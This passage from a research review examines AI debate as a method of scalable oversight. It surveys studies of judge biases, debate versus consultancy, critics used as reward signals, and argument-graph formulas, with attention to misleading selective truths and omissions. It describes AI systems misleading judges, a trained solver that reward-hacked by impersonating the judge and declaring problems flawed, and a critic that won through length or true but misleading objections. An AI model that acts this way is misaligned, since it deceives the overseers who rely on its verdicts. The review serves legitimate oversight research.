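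- Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one hears first. These versions changed where in the argument the debater placed information that it had already introduced.
- Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers. These versions were longer and contained one extra supporting reason.
- Fallacy oversight is the failure to notice bad reasoning. These versions contained fallacies such as false dilemmas and hasty generalisations.
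- Pro-jargon bias is the tendency to trust technical language. These versions sounded more specialised without containing more evidence.

For each of four stories, Liu and colleagues made one ordinary debate and two versions of each of four manipulations on each side, for a total of 68 debates. They first showed each manipulated debate to six language models acting as judges. They kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, compared with their verdicts on the ordinary debate. Otherwise they generated it again.

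After exclusions, 369 people each judged one debate and received a small bonus if they named the culprit. The manipulations moved judgements towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side's chance of winning was about 17 points higher when it used a manipulation than when its opponent did, because the 8.6 points are measured from the midpoint between those two cases.

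| Manipulation | Shift towards the manipulated side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |

All four estimates are in the same direction, but none is statistically significant on its own, and it is unclear from the study whether some manipulations work better than others. The combined effect is convincing evidence that presentation can sway a judge when the facts available to both sides stay the same. However, the debates were screened for their ability to sway model judges, so ordinary jargon or padding might have a smaller effect.

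A more serious limitation is that the opponent never had a chance to respond to the changes. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent's rebuttal addressed the original version of the argument and could not point out the fallacy or object to the jargon. Irving and colleagues proposed that judges should punish misleading conduct after the opponent exposes it, and this experiment doesn't test that safeguard. The title's claim that these biases compromise debate therefore goes further than the design supports.

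Judges who noticed the manipulation seemed to resist it. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, they identified that side after giving their verdict, so some may have called it biased because they had already rejected it.

Speaking order may have mattered more than any of the manipulations. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the right answer spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The first speaker therefore won 63% of the verdicts in the first case and 59% in the second. But each story kept the same speaking order throughout, and there were only two stories in each order, so the stories' content might explain some of the difference.

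The study did not vary which facts the debaters left out. Both sides opened every debate with facts selected to favour their position, and these openings stayed the same when the experimenters added a manipulation. No condition hid a decisive fact to see whether the verdict changed. The verbosity condition comes closest to selective truth, because it added a reason as well as words.

The rule against new evidence in the final round stops debaters from saving a surprise for the end, but it could also keep an omission from being corrected. Suppose two debaters argue about the weekend's weather, and the second speaker doesn't mention the newspaper's forecast until its accusation. The other side has only its rebuttal left, so it cannot use the undercutter that the newspaper is unreliable unless someone has already said so.

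### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges may also discount a fact because it conflicts with what they believe. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical masks. The judges were 34 people who agreed with the scientific mainstream on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each judge said whether a claim was true, took part in a debate or a consultancy, and then answered again. The debaters and advisers were copies of GPT-4o, which argued from relevant sources and cited them. Judges could question the models over three rounds.

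| Judges | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The paper's abstract gives the benefit of debate as 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. These are the differences between final scores in debate and consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The difference between debate and consultancy was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy, while it somewhat raised sceptics' accuracy. The 4.7-point difference among sceptics was not statistically significant.

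Consultancy did badly because an unopposed adviser can be very persuasive when wrong. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it. The judge kept the right answer in only 49.3% of them. Across all sessions, judges' accuracy fell from about 61% to 37% when the adviser argued for the wrong answer and rose from about 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the right one. The advisers had real sources to cite, so some of the misleading arguments may have consisted of selectively chosen true statements, but Rahman and colleagues did not check for this. Advisers could also have misdescribed their sources, since nothing in the protocol verified what they claimed.

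Debate reduced this harm. Mainstream judges abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate. A judge who hears both sides at least learns that contrary evidence exists, even if they don't know what to make of it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and less politically charged subjects. Its 507 participants judged claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One debate was about whether US policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s had restricted an existing market or supported exploratory research. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two answers in three turns of up to 100 words each. The debaters had no special access to the right answer, and the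 judges had no text to check quotations against.

Of the 92 people who judged alone, 38 (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right after it. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but it began from an unusually low score. A 95% interval around the final debate score runs from roughly 47% to 67%, so this group alone doesn't show that judges did better than chance.

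Combining the verdicts of several judges, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Further discussion among the judges did not improve it. Voting can correct mistakes that judges make for different reasons, but it is less likely to correct an omission, because everyone who reads the same debate misses the same fact. To notice the omission, a judge would have to know the fact already or think to ask about it.

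Debate was less reliable with model judges. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this fall was not statistically significant. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy and could cause errors on questions they would have got right alone.

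### Debate as a reward signal for stronger models

If a model judge's verdict serves as the reward in training, a wrong verdict trains the stronger model to repeat whatever persuaded the judge. Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate improves a weaker judge's verdicts for use as rewards. A stronger model solved a problem, and a critic built from the same model said whether it agreed. The two then argued, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the solver defended its answer without a critic. Neither condition required a model to defend an answer it believed to be wrong.

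The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving nearly everything. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem on its own.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge did its own check: consultancy → debate |
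|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The gains for the first three pairs were large, though the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge treated the critic's objection as something to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic said. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

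Five pairs are too few to establish why debate helps some judges and not others. The paper found that a judge's general ability did not predict the result. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added mathematics problems and reported that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of capability. Both accounts imply that a critic does little to help a judge that cannot or will not check the critic's claims.

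In these tasks, the judge sees the whole problem and the whole solution, which matters for omission because the critic has no hidden document to reveal. The critic can still contribute a counterexample that the judge had not thought of.

Google DeepMind's paper describes training models on the judge's verdicts. Without a critic, the solver learned to impersonate the judge in its answers and to declare problems flawed. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and did not collapse afterwards. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with an answer key.

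The trained critic may also have produced misleading but true arguments. It was rewarded only for making the judge reject the solution, even when the solution was right. With the standard judge, it learned to point out steps that the solver really had skipped, and the judge found these objections convincing. But the judge was supposed to decide only whether the final answer was correct, so a true complaint about a missing step could lead it to reject a correct answer. Training would have produced such arguments without anyone asking for them, although *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* doesn't report how often these complaints defeated correct answers.

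The researchers also had to limit how much the critic could write. In early tests without a limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length. Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced but left less room to explain subtle errors. Such limits would also leave a debater less room to supply missing facts.

### Resolving disagreements instead of debating

If winning gives debaters a reason to withhold facts, one remedy is to stop rewarding them for winning. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, asked two models that disagreed to work out the right answer together. In each turn, both models identify the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. If they agree, the exchange ends and the judge sees the result. If they still disagree after five turns, the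 judge chooses.

They compared this with debate on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. On every question, exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Method | Average accuracy of judges |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Independent advice from both models | 57.0% |
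| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations of models, judges and question sets. Debate did about as well as choosing at random between the two proposed answers. It also did worse than showing the judge two independent arguments, so in this experiment the rebuttals seem to have confused weak judges more than they helped them. Disagreement resolution's advantage over debate disappeared with stronger judges.

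However, the judge contributed very little to the successful method. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and in the cases that Jiang and colleagues examined, the judge accepted what they had agreed on at least 99.5% of the time. The outcome therefore depended mostly on one model persuading the other. A user who knew which model was generally better would have gained from the discussion in only one of the two pairs. Trusting the better model would have given 64.4% for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 56.5% for disagreement resolution, and 64.9% for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, compared with 67.6%.

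Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) make the same kind of comparison with people in *Confirmation Bias*. In a preliminary experiment, 192 participants answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked to it were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw a short argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which is not significantly different from the model alone. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people in an earlier, more successful experiment may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. This strategy works well when the model is usually honest, but it would not catch a model that left something out.

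Honest models should omit less when they collaborate, since a model trying to get the question right has no reason to hide evidence against its own answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally reliable, and acknowledge that a dishonest one would be a problem for both their method and debate. Dishonesty might even be harder to notice in their method than in debate, because if one model persuaded the other with selected truths, the judge would see two experts in agreement and no remaining objection.

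### Finding out why a true answer lost

Nearly all these studies report how often the judge reached the right verdict, but that figure doesn't show why a true answer lost. The other side may have lied without being caught, nobody may have supplied a decisive fact, or someone may have supplied it and the judge gave it too little weight. Checking quotations helps catch lies, and a better-informed opponent can supply missing facts, but neither helps when the judge has the fact and underweights it.

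*Lying with Truths* found that selected truths can mislead language models, and *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) adds evidence that models can also reach one-sided verdicts after seeing evidence for both sides. Its judges assessed real-world claims for which the evidence conflicted, and they had the option of saying that it did. In one condition, a judge listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving its verdict. When the judge wrongly chose one side, its list usually included evidence for the other. Two open-weight models did this less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. The judges that listed opposing evidence apparently faced the kind of deadlock that a Dung graph leaves undecided, but they still chose a side.

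Missing facts may be harder still for a model to notice. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studies models that judge AI-written clinical notes, and calls their failure to notice what a note leaves out "omission blindness". The study compares eighteen judge set-ups, including three versions of one judge's instructions that differ only in how they treat omissions. Debate researchers could use the same approach to test whether judges do better when told to look for missing evidence.

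Researchers could also code existing transcripts. Elasky and colleagues already did this for one question, whether the judge checked the answer itself. A similar review could identify the facts that settle each case, then record whether either debater mentioned them, whether the opponent explained their importance, and whether the judge took them into account. Stories suit this work because the complete text is available. Liu and colleagues numbered every sentence in their stories and released all 68 debates, so researchers could trace which clues reached the judge.

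The story about Eddie would also make a good experiment. His mother says she realised he was missing when she found his packed lunch still on the kitchen counter, but the detectives have seen the lunch in his school locker. A debater could accuse Eddie using only true statements and never mention the locker. Experimenters could vary whether the opponent knows about the lunch, as in the test suggested for cross-examination. They could also add an opponent who knows but may not introduce new evidence in the last round, and give other judges the same debate with the lunch included from the start. The difference in verdicts would measure how much harm the omission did and how much of it the opponent undid.

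## Experiments that add argument graphs to model judgement

A judge who hears a decisive fact but gives it too little weight might do better if a formula did the weighing. Several research groups have tried this with language models. A model turns a text into a graph of arguments, and a formula calculates which conclusion the graph favours. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, compare systems of this kind and add two of their own. They divide the method into four stages:

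1. Collect arguments and decide which ones support or attack which others.
2. Give each argument a strength, or rank the arguments that conflict.
3. Apply a formula to find each argument's final strength, or to find the grounded extension.
4. Turn the result into a verdict, either by a fixed rule or by showing it to a language model that decides.

A fact that the debaters left out can enter the graph only at the first stage, and only if the system searches for evidence or writes its own arguments. The later stages evaluate what the graph already contains.

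### From statuses to strengths

Most of these systems replace the three statuses in Dung's theory with numbers. A quantitative bipolar framework is a tuple ⟨A, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩, where A is a set of arguments, R⁻ records which arguments attack which, R⁺ records which support which, and τ gives each argument a starting strength between 0 and 1. A formula then computes each argument's final strength from its starting strength and the final strengths of its attackers and supporters.

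Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use a formula called DF-QuAD. It first combines the strengths v₁, …, vₙ of an argument's supporters into one number,

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ),

and does the same for its attackers. F is 0 if there are none. Let v₀ be the argument's starting strength, s the combined strength of its supporters and t that of its attackers. The final strength is

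- v₀ + (1 − v₀)(s − t) if s is greater than t
- v₀ − v₀(t − s) if t is greater than s
- v₀ if they are equal.

An argument's strength moves part of the way towards 1 if its supporters are stronger, or towards 0 if its attackers are. The calculation begins with arguments that have no attackers or supporters, which keep their starting strengths, and follows the arrows to the claim.

Suppose the claim is that the weekend will be sunny, and it starts with a strength of 0.5. The newspaper's forecast (P) supports it with strength 0.8. The claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, so a system that accepts anything at or above 0.5 accepts it. If someone then discloses the television forecast (T), which attacks the claim with strength 0.9, the final strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 and the system rejects the claim. DF-QuAD calculates both results correctly from the graph it is applied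 to, so any omission in that graph carries over into the result.

The unreliability of the paper (U) attacks P. If U has a strength of 0.9, it reduces P from 0.8 to 0.08. The four disclosures from the original forecast graph then give these results:

| Arguments disclosed | Final strength of P | Final strength of "sunny" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.90 | true |
| P, T | 0.80 | 0.45 | false |
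| P, U | 0.08 | 0.54 | true |
| P, U, T | 0.08 | 0.09 | false |

The third row shows a problem with the cut-off. A hearer who knows only that an unreliable paper predicts sun has almost no reason to expect any particular weather. The value of 0.54 reflects this well, but the fixed rule turns it into "true". A judge would do better to see the number, or to be allowed to leave the question open when the result is close to 0.5.

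The result also depends on what the starting strengths measure. A model that rates arguments by their truth would give P a strength of 1, because the paper does predict sun. T would then lower the claim only to 0.55, and the system would still accept it. One remedy is to give each arrow its own weight and multiply the argument's strength by it. P can then keep its strength of 1, while its arrow has a weight of 0.1 because the prediction is poor evidence about the weather. The graph can represent an undercutter as a reason to lower the arrow's weight.

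### A model that writes its own arguments

ArgLLM, a system by Freedman and colleagues, gets its arguments from a language model, so no debater has to disclose anything. It prompts the model for one argument supporting a claim and one attacking it, has the model rate both, and applies DF-QuAD. A deeper version also prompts for a supporter and an attacker of each of these, which makes seven arguments including the claim. The model may decline if it can't generate a convincing argument. If the model has information that the newspaper is unreliable, this procedure can elicit it, much as a critical question would.

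Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLM on true-or-false claims adapted from three question sets, which covered common misconceptions, multi-step general knowledge and medicine. They compared it with three simpler methods, which were asking the model directly, asking for its confidence, and having it reason step by step first. They used seven models on all three sets and an eighth, GPT-4o, on the medical claims only. Some version of ArgLLM beat all three simpler methods in six of the 22 combinations of model and question set.

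One version of ArgLLM started the claim at a neutral 0.5, and another started it at the model's own estimate. With one argument on each side, starting from the model's estimate gave better results in 21 of the 22 comparisons. For example, GPT-4o judged 74% of the medical claims correctly from a neutral start and 83% from its own estimate, but it scored 85% when asked directly. The arguments alone were therefore less informative than the model's unaided opinion. Averaged over all 22 comparisons, ArgLLM starting from the model's estimate was only about 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the model's stated confidence without arguments.

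The paper's example about whether Spain once banned Kepler's works shows how much a claim's starting strength can matter. The supporting argument has a strength of 0.85, the attacking argument has 0.70, and the claim ends at 0.75. DF-QuAD would give 0.575 from a neutral start of 0.5, so the claim must have started at about 0.71.

The main advantage Freedman and colleagues claim for ArgLLM is that people can see how it reached a verdict and contest it. In one of their examples, the system wrongly rejects a claim because it rated a fallacious attacking argument at 0.9. A user who notices the fallacy lowers the rating to 0.5, and the verdict changes. Freedman and colleagues also prove that in tree-shaped graphs, adding an argument linked to the claim by an odd number of attacks never raises the claim's strength, and adding one linked by an even number never lowers it. An opponent who discloses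 U can therefore be sure that it won't strengthen "sunny", but a judge who has never heard of U has no reason to contest the verdict.

### Predicting who won a debate

Han and colleagues tested several methods of predicting a debate's outcome from its text. They used 2,186 cases from six collections of real debates and removed any text that gave the outcome away. The outcomes included which side won an online debate, whether a reply changed another person's mind, and whether the petitioner won a US Supreme Court case.

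Han and colleagues' own method, Qnt-Arg, builds its graph around the debate's speakers. For each speaker, a language model reads the debate from that speaker's point of view and writes an argument for or against the predicted outcome. In a second round, it writes two more arguments for each speaker, one supporting and one attacking first-round arguments. The language model separately rates how good each argument is and how well it supports or attacks its target. A second kind of model, which Han and colleagues call a decision model, returns probabilities for fixed answers and supplies the claim's starting strength. DF-QuAD with weighted arrows then calculates the claim's final strength from these ratings and the starting strength.

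| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model, asked directly | 74.38% |
| Language model, majority of five answers | 76.44% |
| Decision model, asked directly | 76.99% |
| ArgLLM, one round / two rounds | 65.69% / 64.64% |
| Qnt-Arg, one round / two rounds | 78.32% / 78.41% |

Qnt-Arg was 1.42 percentage points more accurate than the best simple method, or 31 more correct predictions out of 2,186. ArgLLM uses the same kind of formula as Qnt-Arg but did far worse than asking the model directly.

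Han and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the two-round version, and the results suggest how much the formula itself contributes.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 78.41% |
| One combined rating for each argument and its arrow | 76.72% |
| Claim starts at the language model's estimate | 75.30% |
| Claim starts at 0.5 | 74.75% |
| Claim starts at 0.5, combined ratings | 72.37% |
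| Language model decides from the graph, ratings and starting strength | 75.07% |
| Language model decides from the arguments alone | 73.92% |

When the claim starts with a neutral strength, the graph does about as well as asking the language model directly. When the starting strength comes from a model's own answer, the graph adds 0.9 points to the language model's accuracy and 1.4 points to the decision model's. Most of the final score therefore comes from the starting strength.

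The formula scored 3.3 points higher than a language model given the whole graph, but this gap overstates the formula's contribution. The language model was also given the decision model's estimate and scored 75.07%, whereas copying that estimate would have scored 76.99%. The formula's advantage comes partly from making smaller, more controlled changes to an estimate that was already good.

Building the graph well mattered more. The version with a neutral start and combined ratings uses ArgLLM's settings but takes its arguments from the actual speakers, and it scored 7.7 points higher. Rating arguments and arrows separately added another 1.7 points to the complete method. This second gain is encouraging for misleading-but-true arguments, because a judge must be able to rate a statement as true and its bearing on the conclusion as weak.

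The formula helped most when the decision model was unsure. Where that model was at least 80% confident, Qnt-Arg corrected 25 of its mistakes and introduced 33 new ones. A judge who is confidently wrong after hearing a one-sided case falls in this high-confidence group, so these figures give little reason to expect that Qnt-Arg would correct the error.

The labels in these collections record who won or who persuaded whom, so the scores do not measure truth. If a debater cited only two of ten trials and convinced an audience that a drug works, the correct prediction would be that this debater won. A system that detected the selective citation and favoured the opponent would be marked wrong.

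For example, an audience in one of Han and colleagues' own cases heard a debate on whether sport should accept performance-enhancing drugs, and support for the proposal rose by 19 percentage points. The decision model gave the side in favour only a 38.5% chance of winning. Qnt-Arg raised that side's final score to 52.6% after adding two rebuttals to the effect that the other side's emotional anecdotes would reinforce existing opposition but not win over undecided listeners. The rebuttals were a good prediction about the audience, but they did not address whether sport should accept the drugs.

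### Checking claims against retrieved evidence

Fact-checking experiments are closer to the judge's real task, because their labels record whether a claim is true. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) applies a quantitative bipolar framework to retrieved documents. Each passage becomes an argument with a starting strength of 0.5. A language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant, and then looks for support and contradiction between passages. The system discards irrelevant passages, computes the claim's final strength, and calls the claim true if that strength is at least 0.5. If no relevant passages remain, the language model answers without evidence.

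One of their two test sets, RAGuard, is unusually relevant to misleading true statements. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, built it from 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates and 16,331 documents from Reddit discussions. They say its misleading documents distort the facts through framing, omission or bias, and rarely through explicit falsehood. Every model they tested did worse with retrieved documents than with none. Human annotators did better than the models.

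ArgRAG avoided this loss of accuracy. Using GPT-4o mini and ten passages per claim, it was right on 81.3% of RAGuard claims. The model alone scored 77.1% without documents and 71.3% when it simply read them. Results were similar with two other models, and Zhu and colleagues found that recording conflicts between passages helped most on this data set. An argument graph can help a model handle one-sided documents when the search also finds others that contradict them.

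The result is weaker evidence about omission than it appears. Zeng and colleagues labelled a document misleading if GPT-4 gave the wrong verdict after reading it. Nobody checked that the document's statements were true, and some harmless documents may have been labelled misleading because GPT-4 would have got the claim wrong anyway. Only 30% of the claims have any misleading documents, so an overall score doesn't measure how ArgRAG handled those documents. Some of ArgRAG's advantage may come from discarding irrelevant passages, which make up nearly three quarters of the collection.

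ArgRAG did much worse in Han and colleagues' experiments, which used a newer language model and different fact-checking data. Their own method for this task, Qlt-Arg, uses an ordinary Dung framework. When two pieces of evidence contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other. The system computes the grounded extension, then gives a language model all the evidence, the credibility scores and a list of the accepted items. The table shows accuracy with ten pieces of evidence per question.

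| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no evidence | 78.6% | 68.0% | 84.0% |
| Language model with evidence | 78.2% | 78.0% | 83.0% |
| Decision model with evidence | 76.3% | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| ArgRAG | 68.7% | 62.3% | 79.5% |
| Qlt-Arg on every question | 80.3% | 77.9% | 82.0% |
| Qlt-Arg only where it rejects some evidence | 78.4% | 80.5% | 84.0% |

The two sets of ArgRAG results may differ because the language models it was compared with differed in how well they used evidence. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, reading the evidence made the models less accurate, so the graph could help by preventing that loss. Han and colleagues' model used evidence at least reasonably well on its own, and reducing ten passages to labels and numbers probably discarded information the model could have used.

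Qlt-Arg's gains are small. On AVeriTeC it beat the decision model by half a point, or one question if the set had about 200, as the percentages suggest. On DeepFact-Bench it won by one point with five pieces of evidence but lost with ten. Han and colleagues introduced the rule in the last row after examining results on the same questions, so its scores may be slightly too high.

The formal step usually excluded no evidence, because the system had found no contradiction that it could resolve. The grounded extension contained every piece of evidence for 73% of CONFACT questions, 82% of AVeriTeC questions and 93.5% of DeepFact-Bench questions. On CONFACT, the language model scored 78.2% with neither credibility scores nor the list of accepted items, 78.5% with the scores alone, 76.7% with the list alone and 80.3% with both. The model apparently could not use the list well without the scores.

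One CONFACT question, whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole in a man's oesophagus, is close to an example of misleading selection. A CNET headline said that it had, but the article explained that the man had torn his oesophagus by vomiting, and *Time* had published a correction. The language model answered "yes" after reading all the passages. Qlt-Arg rated the article's text above its headline, 0.62 to 0.40, so the text attacked the headline and the grounded extension excluded the headline. The model then answered "no". If the graph had contained only the headline, nothing would have attacked it.

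Han and colleagues report that two related systems, ArgCheck and LLM-ASPIC+, also pass a grounded extension to a language model that makes the final decision. ArgCheck gives some sources priority over others, and LLM-ASPIC+ extracts preferences between rules. Neither kind of preference helps a judge who has seen only one of the conflicting arguments.

### Judges who agree on the wrong answer

An argument graph might also make verdicts more consistent. In *GRASP*, Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to rank the arguments in 300 computer-generated debates. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones), averaged 0.34 for collections of separately written arguments and 0.31 for turn-by-turn debates. When the models only scored how strongly each argument attacked each of the others, and a formula produced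 the ranking, agreement rose to about 0.62 for both kinds of debate.

Explaining the formula's aim to the models and letting them rank the arguments themselves did not have this effect. Agreement rose slightly to 0.39 in the first setting but dropped to 0.06 in the second. In one debate, five of the six models put an argument for requiring search warrants between 5th and 20th place when they ranked directly, but all six put it first or second when they used the formula.

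Consistency is valuable in a judge, but GRASP measures what Misra and colleagues call structural sufficiency, or how well an argument withstands the attacks actually made against it. They state that it does not measure truth, and an argument that nobody attacks passes by default. Six judges who see the same incomplete debate would therefore tend to agree that the misleading argument is strong.

The earlier example of a manufacturer that hides a threat shows the effect. The drug trial (D) faces an inspector's report (M), the inspector's withdrawal (W) attacks the report, and the threat to sue (L) attacks the withdrawal. If every attack has full strength, GRASP's default settings give each argument in this chain a score of

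(1 + 0.6d) / (1 + a),

where a is the total score of its attackers and d the total score of the arguments that attack those attackers.

| Argument | Score with everything disclosed | Score with L hidden |
|---|---|---|
| D (trial) | 0.63 | 1.07 |
| M (report) | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| W (withdrawal) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| L (threat) | 1.00 | – |

By hiding L, the manufacturer moves its trial from third place to first. The paper's simpler yes-or-no definition does worse because it counts an attack as answered once anything attacks the attacker. D therefore passes even when L is in the graph, since W attacks M and the definition does not account for L discrediting W. The grounded extension handles this case correctly.

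Misra and colleagues suggest using GRASP alongside a measure of persuasiveness to flag arguments that are more convincing than their support in the debate warrants. This could catch a popular argument that the other side has refuted. It would miss an argument whose refutation nobody has mentioned, because that argument would score well on both measures.

### Graphs for human judges

People might use a graph differently than a formula does. A judge who looks at a diagram of the drug debate could notice that nobody has attacked the step from two trials to the conclusion, and ask why. But a neat diagram could also make an incomplete argument look complete.

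A 2022 study by Srdjan Vesic, Bruno Yun and Predrag Teovanovic, cited in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025), found that people's judgements followed the principles behind graded argument formulas more closely when they saw the arguments as a graph. A graph should therefore help people take account of a counterargument that is already in front of them, but they can follow these principles without noticing that an argument is missing.

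The experiments with ArgLLM, ArgRAG, Qnt-Arg, Qlt-Arg and GRASP measured the accuracy or consistency of software, so they do not fill this gap. Freedman and colleagues planned to evaluate ArgLLM with people, and Misra and colleagues list human studies as future work. In a useful test, researchers would give two groups of judges the same debate with a known omission, show only one group a graph, and count how many judges in each group ask about the missing fact. A third group could see a graph that marks each unattacked step with a critical question, which would show whether any benefit comes from the diagram or from the question.

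### Extracting the wrong graph

Even when a debater discloses the decisive fact, the system may put it in the wrong place in the argument graph. Sanayei and colleagues tested whether language models can recover an argument graph from a conversation. They took debates that people had turned into graphs, one set from the play *Twelve Angry Men* and another from Debatepedia, a collection of arguments for and against proposals. After removing the arrows, they asked four models to rank the arguments by strength. They computed the reference ranking by applying QuAD, an older relative of DF-QuAD, to the original graph, with every argument starting at a strength of 0.5.

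They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. With a simple instruction, the models averaged 0.11 on both sets. With three worked examples and instructions to reason step by step, they reached 0.46 on Debatepedia and 0.35 on the play. The four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, are long out of date, and current ones would probably do better. The reference ranking also treats every argument as equally good at the outset, which a sensible judge would not do, so a low correlation doesn't always mean the model judged badly.

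The models' attempts to redraw the arrows are more informative. Sanayei and colleagues scored them with F1, which combines the share of predicted arrows that were right with the share of real arrows the model found. An arrow counted as right only if the model named both arguments and correctly said whether it was an attack or a support. The best average scores were 0.71 on Debatepedia and 0.59 on the play.

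Disclosing an argument can fail to change the verdict if a system misses a few arrows. In the shortest act of the play, the best method found 77% of the arrows. The manufacturer's chain from L to D has three arrows. If a system found each with a probability of 0.77, independently of the others, it would find all three only 46% of the time. A system that misses the arrow from L to W reaches the same verdict as if the manufacturer had hidden L.

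The order of speaking also influenced the models, so it can affect which graph a model draws. When the researchers shuffled the arguments without changing their relations, the correlation for Llama 3 70B with worked examples fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on Debatepedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play.

de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, found similar weaknesses in 51 debates involving language models. Five professional annotators agreed closely on the parts and quality of the arguments (a weighted kappa of 0.86) and much less on who had won (0.41). Agreement between the annotators and four language models ranged from 0 to 0.6 depending on the model and the question. The models often reported that a speaker had given no reasons when the annotators had found some. They also picked a winner that matched their own scores for the arguments only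 55% of the time, compared with 73% for people. These models are old too, but the human figures support the idea of judging a debate in small pieces. People could agree on the pieces even when they disagreed about the result.

Different models can also produce very different graphs of the same debate. In an example from Misra and colleagues, some models rated roughly half to two thirds of all ordered pairs of arguments as having at least a slight attack, while others rated more than 95% that way. The attack scores still followed similar patterns, which is why GRASP's rankings agreed. A method that depends on whether a particular arrow exists, such as the grounded extension, would be more sensitive to these differences.

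A debater can disclose a fact in a way that keeps it out of the graph. ArgRAG treats each passage as one argument, though Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a passage may contain several, some of which contradict each other. Suppose a debater writes a long paragraph about the success of trials 1 and 2 and mentions in a subordinate clause that the other eight have also reported. A model that must give the paragraph one label will probably choose "supports", so the graph will contain no attack on the claim even though the debater told the judge about the other trials.

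### Choosing the numbers

Even after the system has drawn the graph, the verdict can depend on starting strengths that nobody can justify precisely. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two passages support a claim and one contradicts it. When every passage starts at 0.5, the system accepts the claim. A user who thinks one of the supporting studies is poor and the contradicting one is good lowers the first to 0.1 and raises the second to 0.9. The claim's strength drops to 0.46, and the system rejects the claim.

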